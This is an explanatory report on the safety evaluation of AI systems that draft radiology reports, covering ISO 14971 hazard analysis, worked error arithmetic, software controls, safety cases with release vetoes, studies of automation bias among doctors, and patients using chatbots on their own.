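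A failure analysis also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use the maker did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. For example, patients may show their scans to a chatbot. ISO allows makers of products that are not medical devices to use the same process, so a chatbot company could apply it without first settling whether its product is legally a device.

ISO 14971 does not set an acceptable level of risk. Manufacturers have to write their own criteria, so two manufacturers could both follow the standard and release systems with very different error rates.

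### What the machine-learning guidance leaves out

In June 2026, ISO (2026) published guidance on applying the standard to machine learning. The final draft, which the Slovenian standards body SIST circulated as *Medical devices* (2026), advises makers to set a device's acceptance criteria at the start of development, before test results can influence them. It also recommends a risk team that includes people who understand machine learning, software validation, usability and the clinical workflow.

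NSF, a testing and certification organisation, reports in *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) that the guidance contains a 15-row table of hazards, harms and possible controls, with overtrust among its subjects. NSF finds the table useful but says the guidance seldom explains how to measure a risk or how much of it to tolerate.

The guidance does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI, including vision-language models that write reports. NSF calls this exclusion "conceptually leaky" because language models are also machine-learning models, and a maker could restrict one to a few fixed answers. The guidance works best for software with a limited set of outputs and a definable right answer, and free-text reports have neither.

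*Regulatory Science Challenges for Generative AI Applications in Medical Devices*, a presentation by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (Garcia and Badano, 2024), describes two other difficulties. When a system accepts any question and can give any answer, its intended use is hard to define. The device maker also may not control the underlying model, so the maker could have to repeat its analysis because a supplier has changed the model.

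Britain's medical device regulator, the MHRA, held a workshop on false statements by language models in February 2025. According to its *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, participants thought ISO 14971 was a useful foundation but wanted specific guidance on how to grade such statements. They suggested that makers could set a maximum rate of false statements before approval and monitor the rate afterwards. Some also proposed sorting uses by risk, with "no-go areas" where a language model should never act without human oversight and "caution zones" where it may work under supervision. Drafting an X-ray report for a radiologist to review would probably belong in a caution zone, while sending the same text straight to a patient would probably belong in a no-go area.

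### Five failures of a chest X-ray assistant

The table below applies the method to a hypothetical assistant that drafts reports on frontal chest X-rays of adults in an emergency department. A radiologist reviews every draft. The release limits are examples, and the maker would set its own before testing.

| Hazard | Harm | Test that reveals it | Control | Release limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong region: a chest report on a film of the shoulder or abdomen | The doctor misses the injury that the film shows | 300 films of other body parts, some with "chest" in their records | Software checks both the recorded body part and the picture | No chest report on any of the 300 films |
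| Wrong side | The doctor drains the healthy side and the collapsed lung goes untreated | 3,000 films with a finding on one side, plus a separate set of mirrored films | Software compares the side in the text with the marked position, and a radiologist reviews the draft | No wrong side in the 3,000 films |
| Related disease: pneumonia instead of lung cancer | Cancer treatment starts months late | A confusion matrix from confirmed cases, with lookalike diseases included | The draft lists dangerous alternatives and recommends a follow-up film | At most 2 percentage points more missed cancers than radiologists reading the same films |
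| Missing image | The doctor relies on a normal report about a film that nobody read | Requests with no file, a blank or damaged file, or another patient's film | Software blocks the request before it reaches the model | No report from any such request |
| Confident error on an unfamiliar case | The radiologist accepts a firm but wrong draft | 60 cases with rare diseases, unusual anatomy or unusual implants | Software withholds doubtful drafts, and the radiologist reads the film unaided | No confident wrong draft in the 60 cases |

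The limits differ in kind because the failures do. Ordinary software can detect a missing file, so even one invented report points to a fault that engineers can find and fix. But radiologists also miss lung cancers on chest films, so a limit of zero for missed cancers would keep out a system that was safer than current care.

When a test allows no errors, the number of cases determines how much a pass proves. By the earlier rule of dividing 3 by the number of cases, 3,000 films with no wrong-side errors rule out an error rate above 0.1%, but 60 unfamiliar cases with no errors rule out only a rate above 5%. Testers cannot list every kind of unfamiliar case in advance, so the maker should also exclude groups it has not tested, such as children, from the intended use.

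Each limit has to apply separately, so that a good result in one row cannot compensate for a failure in another. An overall score can hide such a failure. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 language models 200 text-only radiology questions, for which a radiologist had marked the wrong answers that could cause serious harm. A system that searched a radiology website in several steps raised average accuracy from 73.5% to 78.1%, but the rate at which the models consistently gave dangerous wrong answers stayed at 8.0%.

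The dangerous errors also clustered in a few questions. On the 15 worst, 53% to 97% of the models chose a high-risk answer. A maker can look for such clusters in its own tests and give each one a row in the table.

If the assistant failed the wrong-side limit, the maker could restrict it to flagging films that a radiologist should read first. It would no longer write drafts, so it couldn't name the wrong side, but it would also save the radiologist less work.

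### How many wrong-side errors remain

The remaining risk depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. Suppose a hospital performs 10,000 examinations a year, 20% of them show a finding on one side, the assistant names the wrong side in 5% of those, and reviewers catch 90% of the errors. The assistant would make 100 of these errors a year, and reviewers would miss 10.

- Examinations with a finding on one side: 10,000 × 0.20 = 2,000
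- Drafts with the wrong side: 2,000 × 0.05 = 100
- Errors left after review: 100 × (1 − 0.90) = 10

If reviewers catch only 50 of 100 errors instead of 90, the number they miss rises from 10 to 50. Missed errors increase fivefold even though the catch rate falls by less than half.

| Side-error rate in drafts | Errors left if reviewers catch 90% | Errors left if reviewers catch 50% |
|---|---|---|
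| 5% | 10 | 50 |
| 1% | 2 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 1 |

A better model may not reduce the number of errors that reviewers miss. If the side-error rate falls from 5% to 1% while the catch rate falls from 90% to 50%, the hospital still has 10 wrong-side reports a year. This is plausible because a reviewer would now see a wrong side once in 500 reports instead of once in 100. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) says that users tend to check less carefully as they get used to an accurate system, and warns against treating human oversight as a "fixed" safety control. The real catch rate has to be measured in studies with doctors.

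The 0.1% limit in the hazard table follows from the same arithmetic. This hospital produces 2,000 films a year with a finding on one side. If it will tolerate at most one wrong-side report a year and plans for reviewers who catch only half of these errors, the highest acceptable error rate in the drafts is 1 ÷ (2,000 × 0.5), or 0.1%. To run the test, the hospital would need either 18 months of these films or help from other hospitals.

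Most wrong-side reports would not injure anyone, because doctors examine patients and often look at the film themselves. If 2% of the uncaught errors led to a procedure on the wrong side, 10 errors a year would harm one patient every five years, and 50 would harm one every year. In the standard's notation, P1 is 10 in 10,000 examinations, or 0.1%, and P2 is 2%.

The calculation assumes that reviewers are equally likely to catch every error. They may do worse on the films that mislead the model. For example, a radiologist reading a mirrored film with no side marker could make the same mistake as the assistant.

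### Controls and their weak points

Hospitals store scans in DICOM format, with a header that lists details such as the body part and, for a hand or a knee, the side. Software can compare these details with the model's answer and block a report that describes the left knee when the scan is of the right. This check is much less useful for a chest X-ray, because the image shows both lungs and the header doesn't record which one is diseased. Software could instead work out the side from the image's orientation and the position of a box the model draws around the finding, but if the box is misplaced, the check could confirm the wrong side.

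Headers can also be wrong, and a wrong header may lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Avelar (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts*, tested this with 60 pairs of chest CT series, some with slices removed. Avelar asked models whether both series were complete and covered the same part of the body, and supplied a false header that reported no problem. Claude Haiku 5.5 stopped reporting 2% of the defects it had detected from the image alone when it received the image and header together, and 91% when the header arrived after it had answered. For Nemotron-3.5-VL, an open model, the figures were 43% and 100%.

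Merely asking the models to confirm their decisions reversed none of 1,072 correct detections, so the cause was the header and not the second question. Accurate headers that arrived late also corrected nearly all of the models' mistaken refusals. The models seem to have followed whichever source came last. (Haiku's record of detection is less impressive than it looks, since it also rejected 55% of the sound pairs in this version of the test.)

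Instructing the models to trust the image in any disagreement cut the late reversals to 9% or less. A simple program that compared the pixels missed only 1 of 360 altered views, which was better than most of the models. The test covered missing slices, not body side, but the lesson probably applies there too. Ordinary software should compare the header with the model's answer and send any mismatch to a person rather than have the model resolve it.

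Another check is for contradictions within the report, such as a finding on the right in the description and on the left in the conclusion. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), two radiologists reviewed 50 suspected left-right errors that such a checker had flagged. Both confirmed 30 of them, and at least one confirmed 38. A text checker cannot find the most worrying error, a report that consistently names the wrong side.

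Refusing to answer without a valid image is the most dependable control, because ordinary software can enforce it. Training the model to decline also helps, though it doesn't stop every mirage answer. These controls can still miss a valid film from the wrong patient. Checking that the patient named in the file matches the one in the request will fail if someone entered the wrong patient at the scanner.

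Limiting the permitted questions can reduce false statements a great deal, at least for text. The MHRA workshop examined SmartGuideline, which answers clinicians' questions only from approved British guidance and declines when it finds nothing relevant. Reviewers found no false statements that could have affected a clinical decision in 333 tests, compared with 6 in 80 for GPT-4o alone. The clean result rules out a rate above about 0.9%. But SmartGuideline also wrongly declined 35 times, or 10.5%, when the answer was in its sources, and GPT-4o never did. Workshop participants pointed out that an omission can be as harmful as a false statement if the clinician doesn't know that something is missing. (The developer later worked on reducing these omissions.)

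Software outside the model has to enforce the limits, because the model may not follow an instruction in the prompt. The MHRA found that, without active safeguards, products built on language models may start to perform functions beyond their intended purpose. A limited list of diagnoses may not include the patient's disease, so the list needs an option such as "none of these", and testers need to check that the model uses it.

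A second model can check the first model's reports. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026) built a checker in which an image classifier scores the X-ray for nine findings and a small language model compares the scores with the written report. The checker correctly classified 98.5% of test pairs as consistent or inconsistent, compared with 80.5% for a program that applied keyword rules to the same scores and reports. On a second set, which included reports that were harder to label, the figures were 93.4% and 75.3%.

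These rates measure how well the checker detects disagreement between a report and a set of scores, and either the report or the scores could be wrong. Cheng and colleagues made the pairs by combining reports with scores from other patients, so the test did not measure how many real clinical errors the checker would find. Half of the pairs were inconsistent by design. If instead only 1% of 10,000 reports disagreed with their scores, and the checker missed 1.5% of those and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the rest, it would raise about 99 correct alarms and 149 false ones. The nine scores also don't record which side a finding is on, so this checker could not catch a left-right error.

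Having several models vote gives only limited protection against errors. Wind and colleagues tested four groups of three language models, and on average the majority vote did no better than the best model in the group. On about 6% of the questions, all three models chose the same wrong answer. A hospital that treated unanimous agreement as proof would have accepted all of those errors. A checker with a different design and different training data, such as a narrow image classifier, is less likely to share the first model's mistakes.

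Referral to a person works only if the system can identify which cases to refer. Wind and colleagues measured confidence by how consistently a model answered when asked repeatedly. This measure averaged 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors. A threshold between these averages would probably let many dangerous answers through and refer many correct ones, so the abstention rule is of little use with this measure. Referral also depends on someone being available. In the hospital example, the radiologist reads the film as usual if the draft is withheld, but a patient using a chatbot at home may have to wait weeks for an appointment.

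Makers have to test whether each control creates new risks. In the study by Kim and colleagues, one kind of preference tuning reduced severe misreadings in image captions from 82.5% to 50%, while minor ones rose from 7.5% to 30%. That is a clear improvement, but the maker would have to re-estimate the harm from the minor errors.

### The safety case and the power to veto

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. For the chest X-ray assistant, the main claim could be that it drafts reports on adult chest films in one emergency department without unacceptable risk, provided a radiologist reviews each draft. The maker would support this with a smaller claim for each hazard. The claim about side errors would cite the test that found none in 3,000 films, the model version and prompt, the test of the automatic check,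 and the assumed catch rate of 50%.

A good safety case also lists the evidence against release and the changes that would invalidate the argument. Such changes would include a new model version, a new type of scanner, or a plan to send drafts out before a radiologist has seen them. If a later study found that reviewers caught only 30% of wrong-side errors, readers could identify the failed claim and recalculate the remaining risk.

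England's health service already requires documents of this kind for health software under two standards, DCB0129 for makers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. Shahidipour (2026), in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, explains that makers must give the hospital their clinical safety case report but can keep their ISO 14971 records private, apart from the residual risks. The hospital must then assess the risks in its own setting. The standards don't cover software that is a medical device in its own right and works outside any health IT system. Both are under review, and a public consultation on them ended in September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards*.

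Makers also keep a hazard log, which records the discovery, evaluation, control and monitoring of each hazard, as NHS England's *Clinical Safety* sets out. The five rows of the hazard table could be the log's first entries.

Someone must then accept or refuse the remaining risk. Under ISO 14971, people with what van Vroonhoven calls "the appropriate authority" sign the final report, but the manufacturer chooses them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on safety cases for advanced AI, describes a "risk owner" who decides whether to accept a risk or spend more on reducing it. A risk owner who is also responsible for sales gains from an early release, while patients bear the harm.

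At least two people outside the product team should therefore each be able to stop a release on their own. One is the maker's clinical safety officer, a role that the English standards already require. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer's duties can include judging the evidence that the maker has reduced or accepted each risk. The other is a senior clinician at the hospital, who knows how many films each radiologist reviews in a shift and whether a catch rate of even 50% is realistic. An outside body can also block a release. For some products, NHS England's Clinical Safety Group reviews the safety documents before it issues a "Clinical Authority to Release".

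People with a veto may use it too often, because colleagues will blame them for a harmful release but rarely for a delay. Delay can also hurt patients, for instance if films wait overnight for a radiologist. Setting the limits before testing makes overuse less likely, since there is then a strong case for releasing a system that meets them all, and anyone who still refuses must give a written reason. Management should not be able to overrule a veto because a limit has become inconvenient. If the limit was wrong, the maker can argue for a new one and test the system again on fresh cases.

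## Studies with doctors and patients using the system

The safety case for the chest X-ray assistant was based on the assumption that radiologists would catch half of its wrong-side errors. Tests on stored cases can't check that assumption because they don't show what radiologists do with a draft, so researchers have to study doctors using the system. They also have to study patients separately, because patients using a chatbot have no training in reading scans and often have nobody to check the answer.

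### Why a model's own accuracy is a poor guide

Let p be the share of cases that a system gets right, x the share of those cases that the doctor also gets right, and y the share of the system's errors that the doctor corrects. The doctor's accuracy with the system is then

p × x + (1 − p) × y.

Suppose system A is right 90% of the time but makes plausible mistakes, and doctors correct only 20% of them. System B is right 80% of the time and makes conspicuous mistakes, and doctors correct 70% of them. If doctors accept 95% of the right answers from either system, they will be right 87.5% of the time with A and 90% with B. They do better with the less accurate system, and with A they do slightly worse than A would alone. A benchmark measures only how often the system is right on its own, not how often doctors accept its right answers or correct its mistakes.

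Doctors often fail to get the full benefit of a good system. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the unaided group. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), an AI model also did better on 35 chest X-rays than the trainees and students who could see its predictions.

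These comparisons show that a developer can't predict how accurate a doctor will be with a model's help by adding the model's accuracy to the doctor's. They don't show that hospitals should leave out the doctor, because the cases in such experiments usually come with a tidy summary, one right answer, and relevant images that somebody has already picked out.

### From silent running to randomised trials

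In silent running, a system processes live cases as they arrive, but nobody treating the patients sees its output. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a silent run at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals in Illinois. The team's model drafts a report for every X-ray, and a second program searches the drafts for an unexpected pneumothorax that needs urgent attention. Over 80 days in 2024, the system screened 97,651 X-rays and flagged 78. According to the radiologists' reports, 56 of the 78 showed a pneumothorax.

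The radiologists' reports also identified 33 X-rays that met the criteria for an urgent alert, and the program had flagged 24 of them, a sensitivity of 73%. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 85%. For most of the nine it missed, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small or uncertain. Flags were ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists took a median of 24.5 minutes to notify the clinical team. One patient with a large pneumothorax had gone home from the emergency department and had to be called back six hours later.

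Silent running, in which doctors don't see the system's output, tests a system on the hospital's real mix of patients without putting anyone at risk. It can't show that an alert would have kept a patient in hospital, because doctors might have ignored the alert. If the radiologist's report is the reference standard, it also can't reveal cases that both the radiologist and the system missed.

A reader study compares how doctors read cases with and without the system's output. In the crossover version, each doctor reads every case both ways, in two sessions several weeks apart so that they forget the details. Half the cases come with the output in the first session and the other half in the second. This compares each doctor with themselves, so differences in skill between doctors matter less.

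*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used this design with nine readers and 20 brain scans. The software marked possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery) but wrote no text. With its help, the three least experienced readers found every real aneurysm, up from 69% without it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though with so few scans this drop could be due to chance.

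Reader studies are a cheap way to find effects like these, but their conditions are artificial. Half of the 20 scans contained a false mark, far more than a hospital would tolerate. The readers also knew that no patient's care depended on their answers, and no phone calls interrupted them.

In a prospective comparison, doctors use the system on new patients. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes one in which two junior radiologists separately reported each patient's X-ray. One edited a draft from the model and the other wrote a report unaided, and a senior radiologist then produced the final version. Reports that began as model drafts scored slightly higher for quality (4.36 against 4.12). Because both juniors read the same X-rays, easier cases can't explain the difference, but greater skill among the juniors who edited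 drafts could.

Hospitals more often compare the periods before and after they install a system. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam did this for software that assesses lung nodules, using 39,323 chest CT scans. Reporting time fell by almost 15% overall but rose by 7.1% for emergency scans. Other changes between the two years could have contributed to either figure. Still, the emergency result is a reason not to assume that a system will save time on urgent scans.

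A randomised trial assigns patients, doctors or whole departments to the system or to usual care by chance, so the two groups should differ only in whether they used it. Randomising patients is simplest, but a doctor who sees patients in both groups may carry habits from one group to the other. Randomising by department avoids this but requires many more departments.

Trials also need to be large to measure harm. Researchers need about 1,300 scans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in important reporting errors from 4.4% to 2.4%. They need about 47,000 patients in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall in serious injuries from 1 in 1,000 patients to 1 in 2,000. Most trials will therefore measure errors in reports, and readers will have to judge how many of those errors would have hurt someone.

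Three reporting standards apply to these later stages. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small early studies in live care. Researchers who follow it describe the users and their training, how often users agreed with the system, any errors and harms, and any changes to the system during the study. SPIRIT-AI (2020) covers the trial plan, and CONSORT-AI (2020) covers the published report. Under both, researchers state the system's version, how staff selected and supplied the images, what happened to poor-quality images, how the output contributed to decisions, and their method of analysing errors. None of the three standards sets a pass mark. They also predate most report-writing models, so researchers should also report the prompts and settings, as TRIPOD-LLM recommends.

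### What drafted reports do to time and errors

The Northwestern study also tested drafts that radiologists did see. Its model is tiny by current standards, with about 211 million parameters. It receives the new X-ray, one earlier X-ray, the reason for the examination and the radiologist's name, presumably to imitate their style. The draft appears in the radiologist's usual reporting software within seconds.

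Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 reports that began as drafts from the model with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written before they first used it. Average documentation time fell 15.5%, from 189.2 seconds to 159.8. The margin of error was wide, from about 8 to 51 seconds saved per report. Radiologists who did not use the drafts showed no change in speed over the same period, so a general trend in the department is unlikely to explain the difference.

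The radiologists saved less time overall than the headline figure of 29.4 seconds per report implies. At that rate, 11,980 reports should have saved about 98 hours, but the paper gives a total of just over 63, or about 19 seconds per report. The 29.4 seconds comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between radiologists, so the total may be lower because those who read the most X-rays saved less time per report. The radiologists also chose whether to use the draft template, and may have used it more often for X-rays they expected to be quick.

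Other radiologists reviewed 400 of the drafted reports and 400 of the earlier ones without knowing which were which, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Corrections after signing were similarly rare in both groups, at 17 and 16 reports. Radiologists edited the drafts heavily, changing, adding or removing about 31 words for every 100 in a typical chest draft and 63 in drafts for other parts of the body.

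On 30 November 2026, Aidoc, which sells imaging software to hospitals, released a larger evaluation that reports fewer errors. It tested First Read, a product that US regulators have not yet cleared. Aidoc's chief executive, Elad Walach, told MedTech Dive that First Read uses one model to check a scan for more than 100 diseases and then writes a full draft report. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases without knowing which reports had involved First Read. They used a version of RADPEER, a scale American radiologists use to grade each other's reports.

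| | With First Read | Without |
|---|---|---|
| CT: reviewer agreed with the report | 97.0% | 94.5% |
| CT: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Chest X-ray: reviewer agreed with the report | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Chest X-ray: discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 3.3% | 4.8% |

Aidoc reports 45% fewer important discrepancies on CT scans (20 fewer per 1,000) and 31% fewer on chest X-rays (15 fewer per 1,000). If the effect is real, it would matter a lot to a hospital that reads 100,000 scans a year.

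With this many cases, chance is unlikely to explain the result, but bias still could. If radiologists used First Read on simpler scans, or if the better radiologists used it more, the error rate would be lower even if the draft were useless. Reviewers may also recognise the style of a drafted report, and a report that looks thorough could earn a better grade. They can also miss the same finding as the first radiologist, in which case the report counts as correct.

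The rate without First Read also looks high. *RADAR* (2026) reports discrepancies of all kinds in about 3% to 5% of routine readings, though many of these discrepancies do not alter treatment. It also cites a 2.6% rate of discrepancies in emergency scans that required a call to the doctor. The reviewers in the First Read study may have been stricter, or the cases harder. Aidoc describes the results as preliminary and has an obvious interest in them. An independent randomised trial would settle most of these doubts.

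The two studies don't contradict each other. With 400 reports in each group, error rates of 4.4% and 2.4% would mean about 18 reports with errors against 10, a difference that chance could easily produce. The Northwestern reviewers could therefore have missed an improvement as large as Aidoc's, or a deterioration of the same size.

Evidence on time is more consistent, though some of it is weak. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study in which drafts cut the reading time for a chest X-ray from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and improved sensitivity for several findings. The study's corresponding author worked for the model's developer. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists estimated that they took 13 minutes for a CT scan with a draft and 26 without. The developers say that accuracy and safety need a separate evaluation.

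A fast draft is only useful if it needs less correction than the template describing a normal scan that many radiologists already start with. *RadMatch* (2026) compared report-writing models with such a template, which uses no information from the image. Several chest X-ray models did better than the template, but most CT models left more significant errors because they added more unsupported findings than correct ones.

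### What happens when the output is wrong

Average results can hide harm from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement would have been better. Researchers measure this bias by deliberately showing readers incorrect output. The table gives the results of three such experiments.

| Readers | Correct response | Comparison | With wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
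| Inexperienced radiologists | Right category for a mammogram | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | Same | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | Same | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Junior residents | Right next step for a breast finding | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Senior residents | Same | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Inexperienced readers | Artery rated clearly normal | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | Same | 60.0% | 46.7% |
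| Very experienced | Same | 63.3% | 63.3% |

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the mammogram experiment, which Dratsch and colleagues ran with 27 radiologists. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The residents' results come from *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, in which Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainees 15 invented cases with a written cancer risk and interpretation that were wrong in one version of each case. The artery results are from the aneurysm study.

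The baseline in the comparison column differs between studies. In the two breast experiments, it is accuracy with correct output, so the drop includes both the loss of help from correct output and the harm from wrong output. Only the aneurysm study compared wrong output with no output. Without an unaided group, we can't tell how much of the junior residents' 32-point fall was due to harm from wrong output.

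Inexperienced readers were affected most in all three studies, and the consequences could be serious. When the text rated a cancer as low risk, junior residents chose the right next step 48% of the time, compared with 92% when it gave the right risk. In the aneurysm study, the least experienced readers recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for false marks, up from 9 without the software. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up a mark they doubted, for fear of legal trouble, so readers may sometimes defer to the software without believing it.

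Experience was enough protection in some experiments but not in others. Senior residents and very experienced aneurysm readers were almost unaffected, while very experienced mammogram readers still lost 37 points. The type of error may explain the difference. A mammogram category is a graded judgement, and a neighbouring category can look reasonable. The residents read written findings instead of images, and the false risks differed from the true ones by a median of 41 percentage points, which an experienced doctor should notice. Vision-language models often make much subtler errors.

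*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an older analysis of computer marks on mammograms, whose results are more worrying for experts. The marks raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points for the least discriminating readers but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six most discriminating. A hospital that looked only at average sensitivity could miss both effects.

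A system can be helpful overall despite automation bias. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, X-ray readers' accuracy rose 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell 4.8 when it was wrong. On those figures, the feedback raises average accuracy as long as the AI is right more than about 26% of the time. Students' accuracy rose 13.0 points and fell 9.6, so their threshold is about 42%. But this calculation treats all errors as equal, and a missed cancer can outweigh many small improvements.

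### Is a doctor's check enough?

In most of these experiments, the AI output was marks, categories or risk figures, whereas a vision-language model writes a fluent report. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, fluent text could plausibly worsen automation bias, but the studies it reviewed had not tested this directly.

The best experiment on written advice for scans is by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to read 20 cases with no help or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The cases ranged from easy to difficult, and each had a short history and at least one CT or MRI image.

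Radiologists who received step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without help. The other two formats gave smaller gains that could be due to chance. When GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the ranked list gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning gave it 30% of the time.

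Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps doctors to detect errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list of diagnoses. Radiologists who received a single diagnosis with little or no explanation gave the wrong answer 25% to 31% of the time, about as often as those who received the full reasoning. The first diagnosis was also right more often with reasoning (80% of cases) than with the single diagnosis (75%) or the list (65%), so the radiologists were responding to different errors. When the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the benefit of reasoning was no longer significant. They still found a benefit when they adjusted for correctness across all cases.

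The cases counted as following the advice may also include some in which the radiologist would have reached the same wrong diagnosis without help. Even so, the results don't support a plan that relies on doctors catching nearly every error. These radiologists had no time limit and an average of 13.6 years' medical experience, and they still gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis in at least a quarter of cases.

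Omissions in a drafted report are harder to catch than false findings. If a draft mentions a nodule that isn't there, the radiologist can look at that spot and delete the sentence. To find a nodule the draft left out, the radiologist has to search the whole scan as if there were no draft, which is the slow part of the work. The more time drafts save, the more reason a hospital has to check whether radiologists are still doing that search. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, which would make omissions on a large CT scan especially easy to miss.

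*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) tested nearly this situation, using simulated drafts of chest CT reports, half of which contained deliberate errors. Readers worked faster with the drafts, and the difference in clinically significant errors was not statistically significant. But the study had only three readers and 20 scans, so it could have missed a large increase in such errors.

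Doctors may also check less over time, as the MHRA warned. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software reported at first, and 12% by the second year. Each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled over the period, and patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have checked less carefully. The rejection rate alone can't distinguish these explanations, and mortality is not sensitive enough to detect a modest rise in errors. This software gave alerts rather than writing reports, but rejections could fall in the same way with a report-writing system.

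Walach told MedTech Dive that automation is the biggest risk for First Read, and suggested a workflow that forces the radiologist to take some action. A stricter rule would make doctors record their own reading before they see the draft. This protects their independent judgement but removes much of the time saving. It could also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions helped most when doctors received them before forming an opinion.

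A hospital can measure the share of errors its radiologists catch by planting some in draft reports. To keep patients safe, it would use stored scans, or have a second person hold each altered report until someone has corrected it. About 100 planted errors are enough to measure a catch rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points. The errors should include invented findings, omissions, and findings reported on the wrong side of the body, and some should come at the end of a busy shift. Repeating the test after six months would show whether radiologists are catching fewer errors. Even if a radiologist reviews every draft, the hospital does not know what share of errors the review removes until it has run this test.

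### Patients on their own

Most patients can't do the check that these experiments measure. When a chatbot reports a shadow in the right lung, a radiologist can look at the X-ray and disagree, but most patients can only judge whether the answer sounds sensible. In Lynch's skin test, both general-purpose models labelled an invasive melanoma as harmless, an answer that a dermatologist might have rejected on sight.

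According to Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026), nearly half of radiology reports now reach the patient before the doctor who ordered the scan has opened them, and some patients ask a chatbot what the report means.

The clearest evidence on lay users comes from a randomised experiment at the University of Oxford. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek care. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

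When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in less than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right care, such as calling an ambulance or waiting for an appointment, 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time. The people using the models did no better than the control group on either measure.

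Much of the loss happened in the conversation. Users left out important symptoms, and when a model mentioned several conditions, they didn't always pick the right one. In the formula above, x was low because users often didn't end up with an answer the model could give.

The models in that experiment are now old, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and someone actually in pain may describe it more fully. But images add more ways for the conversation to fail, since the patient has to choose which mole to photograph and take the picture in good light, or pick the right CT slice.

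A useful trial would recruit people who are worried about a real skin lesion and randomly assign them to a chatbot or to their usual sources of advice. A dermatologist would then examine everyone, so that nobody with a melanoma went untreated. Researchers would judge the chatbot's diagnoses only by their effect on people's plans, comparing how many people with cancer in each group had planned to see a doctor promptly and how many with harmless lesions had planned an unnecessary visit.

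In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in live care, patients talked to a text chatbot before they saw a specialist. To check whether the chatbot had influenced the doctors, the researchers used a classifier, which could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's summary from the notes of those who did not. This suggests that doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's output, but the evidence is weaker than "compelling", as the researchers call it, because a doctor could follow a few wrong suggestions without making the notes look different as a group. Every patient in the trial also saw a doctor, whereas someone using a chatbot at home may not.

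Many companies once relied on disclaimers to tell users that a chatbot is no substitute for a doctor, but these have nearly disappeared from chatbots' answers. Sonali Sharma, Ahmed Alaa and Roxana Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, gave successive models medical questions, mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs. The share of answers to written questions with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025.

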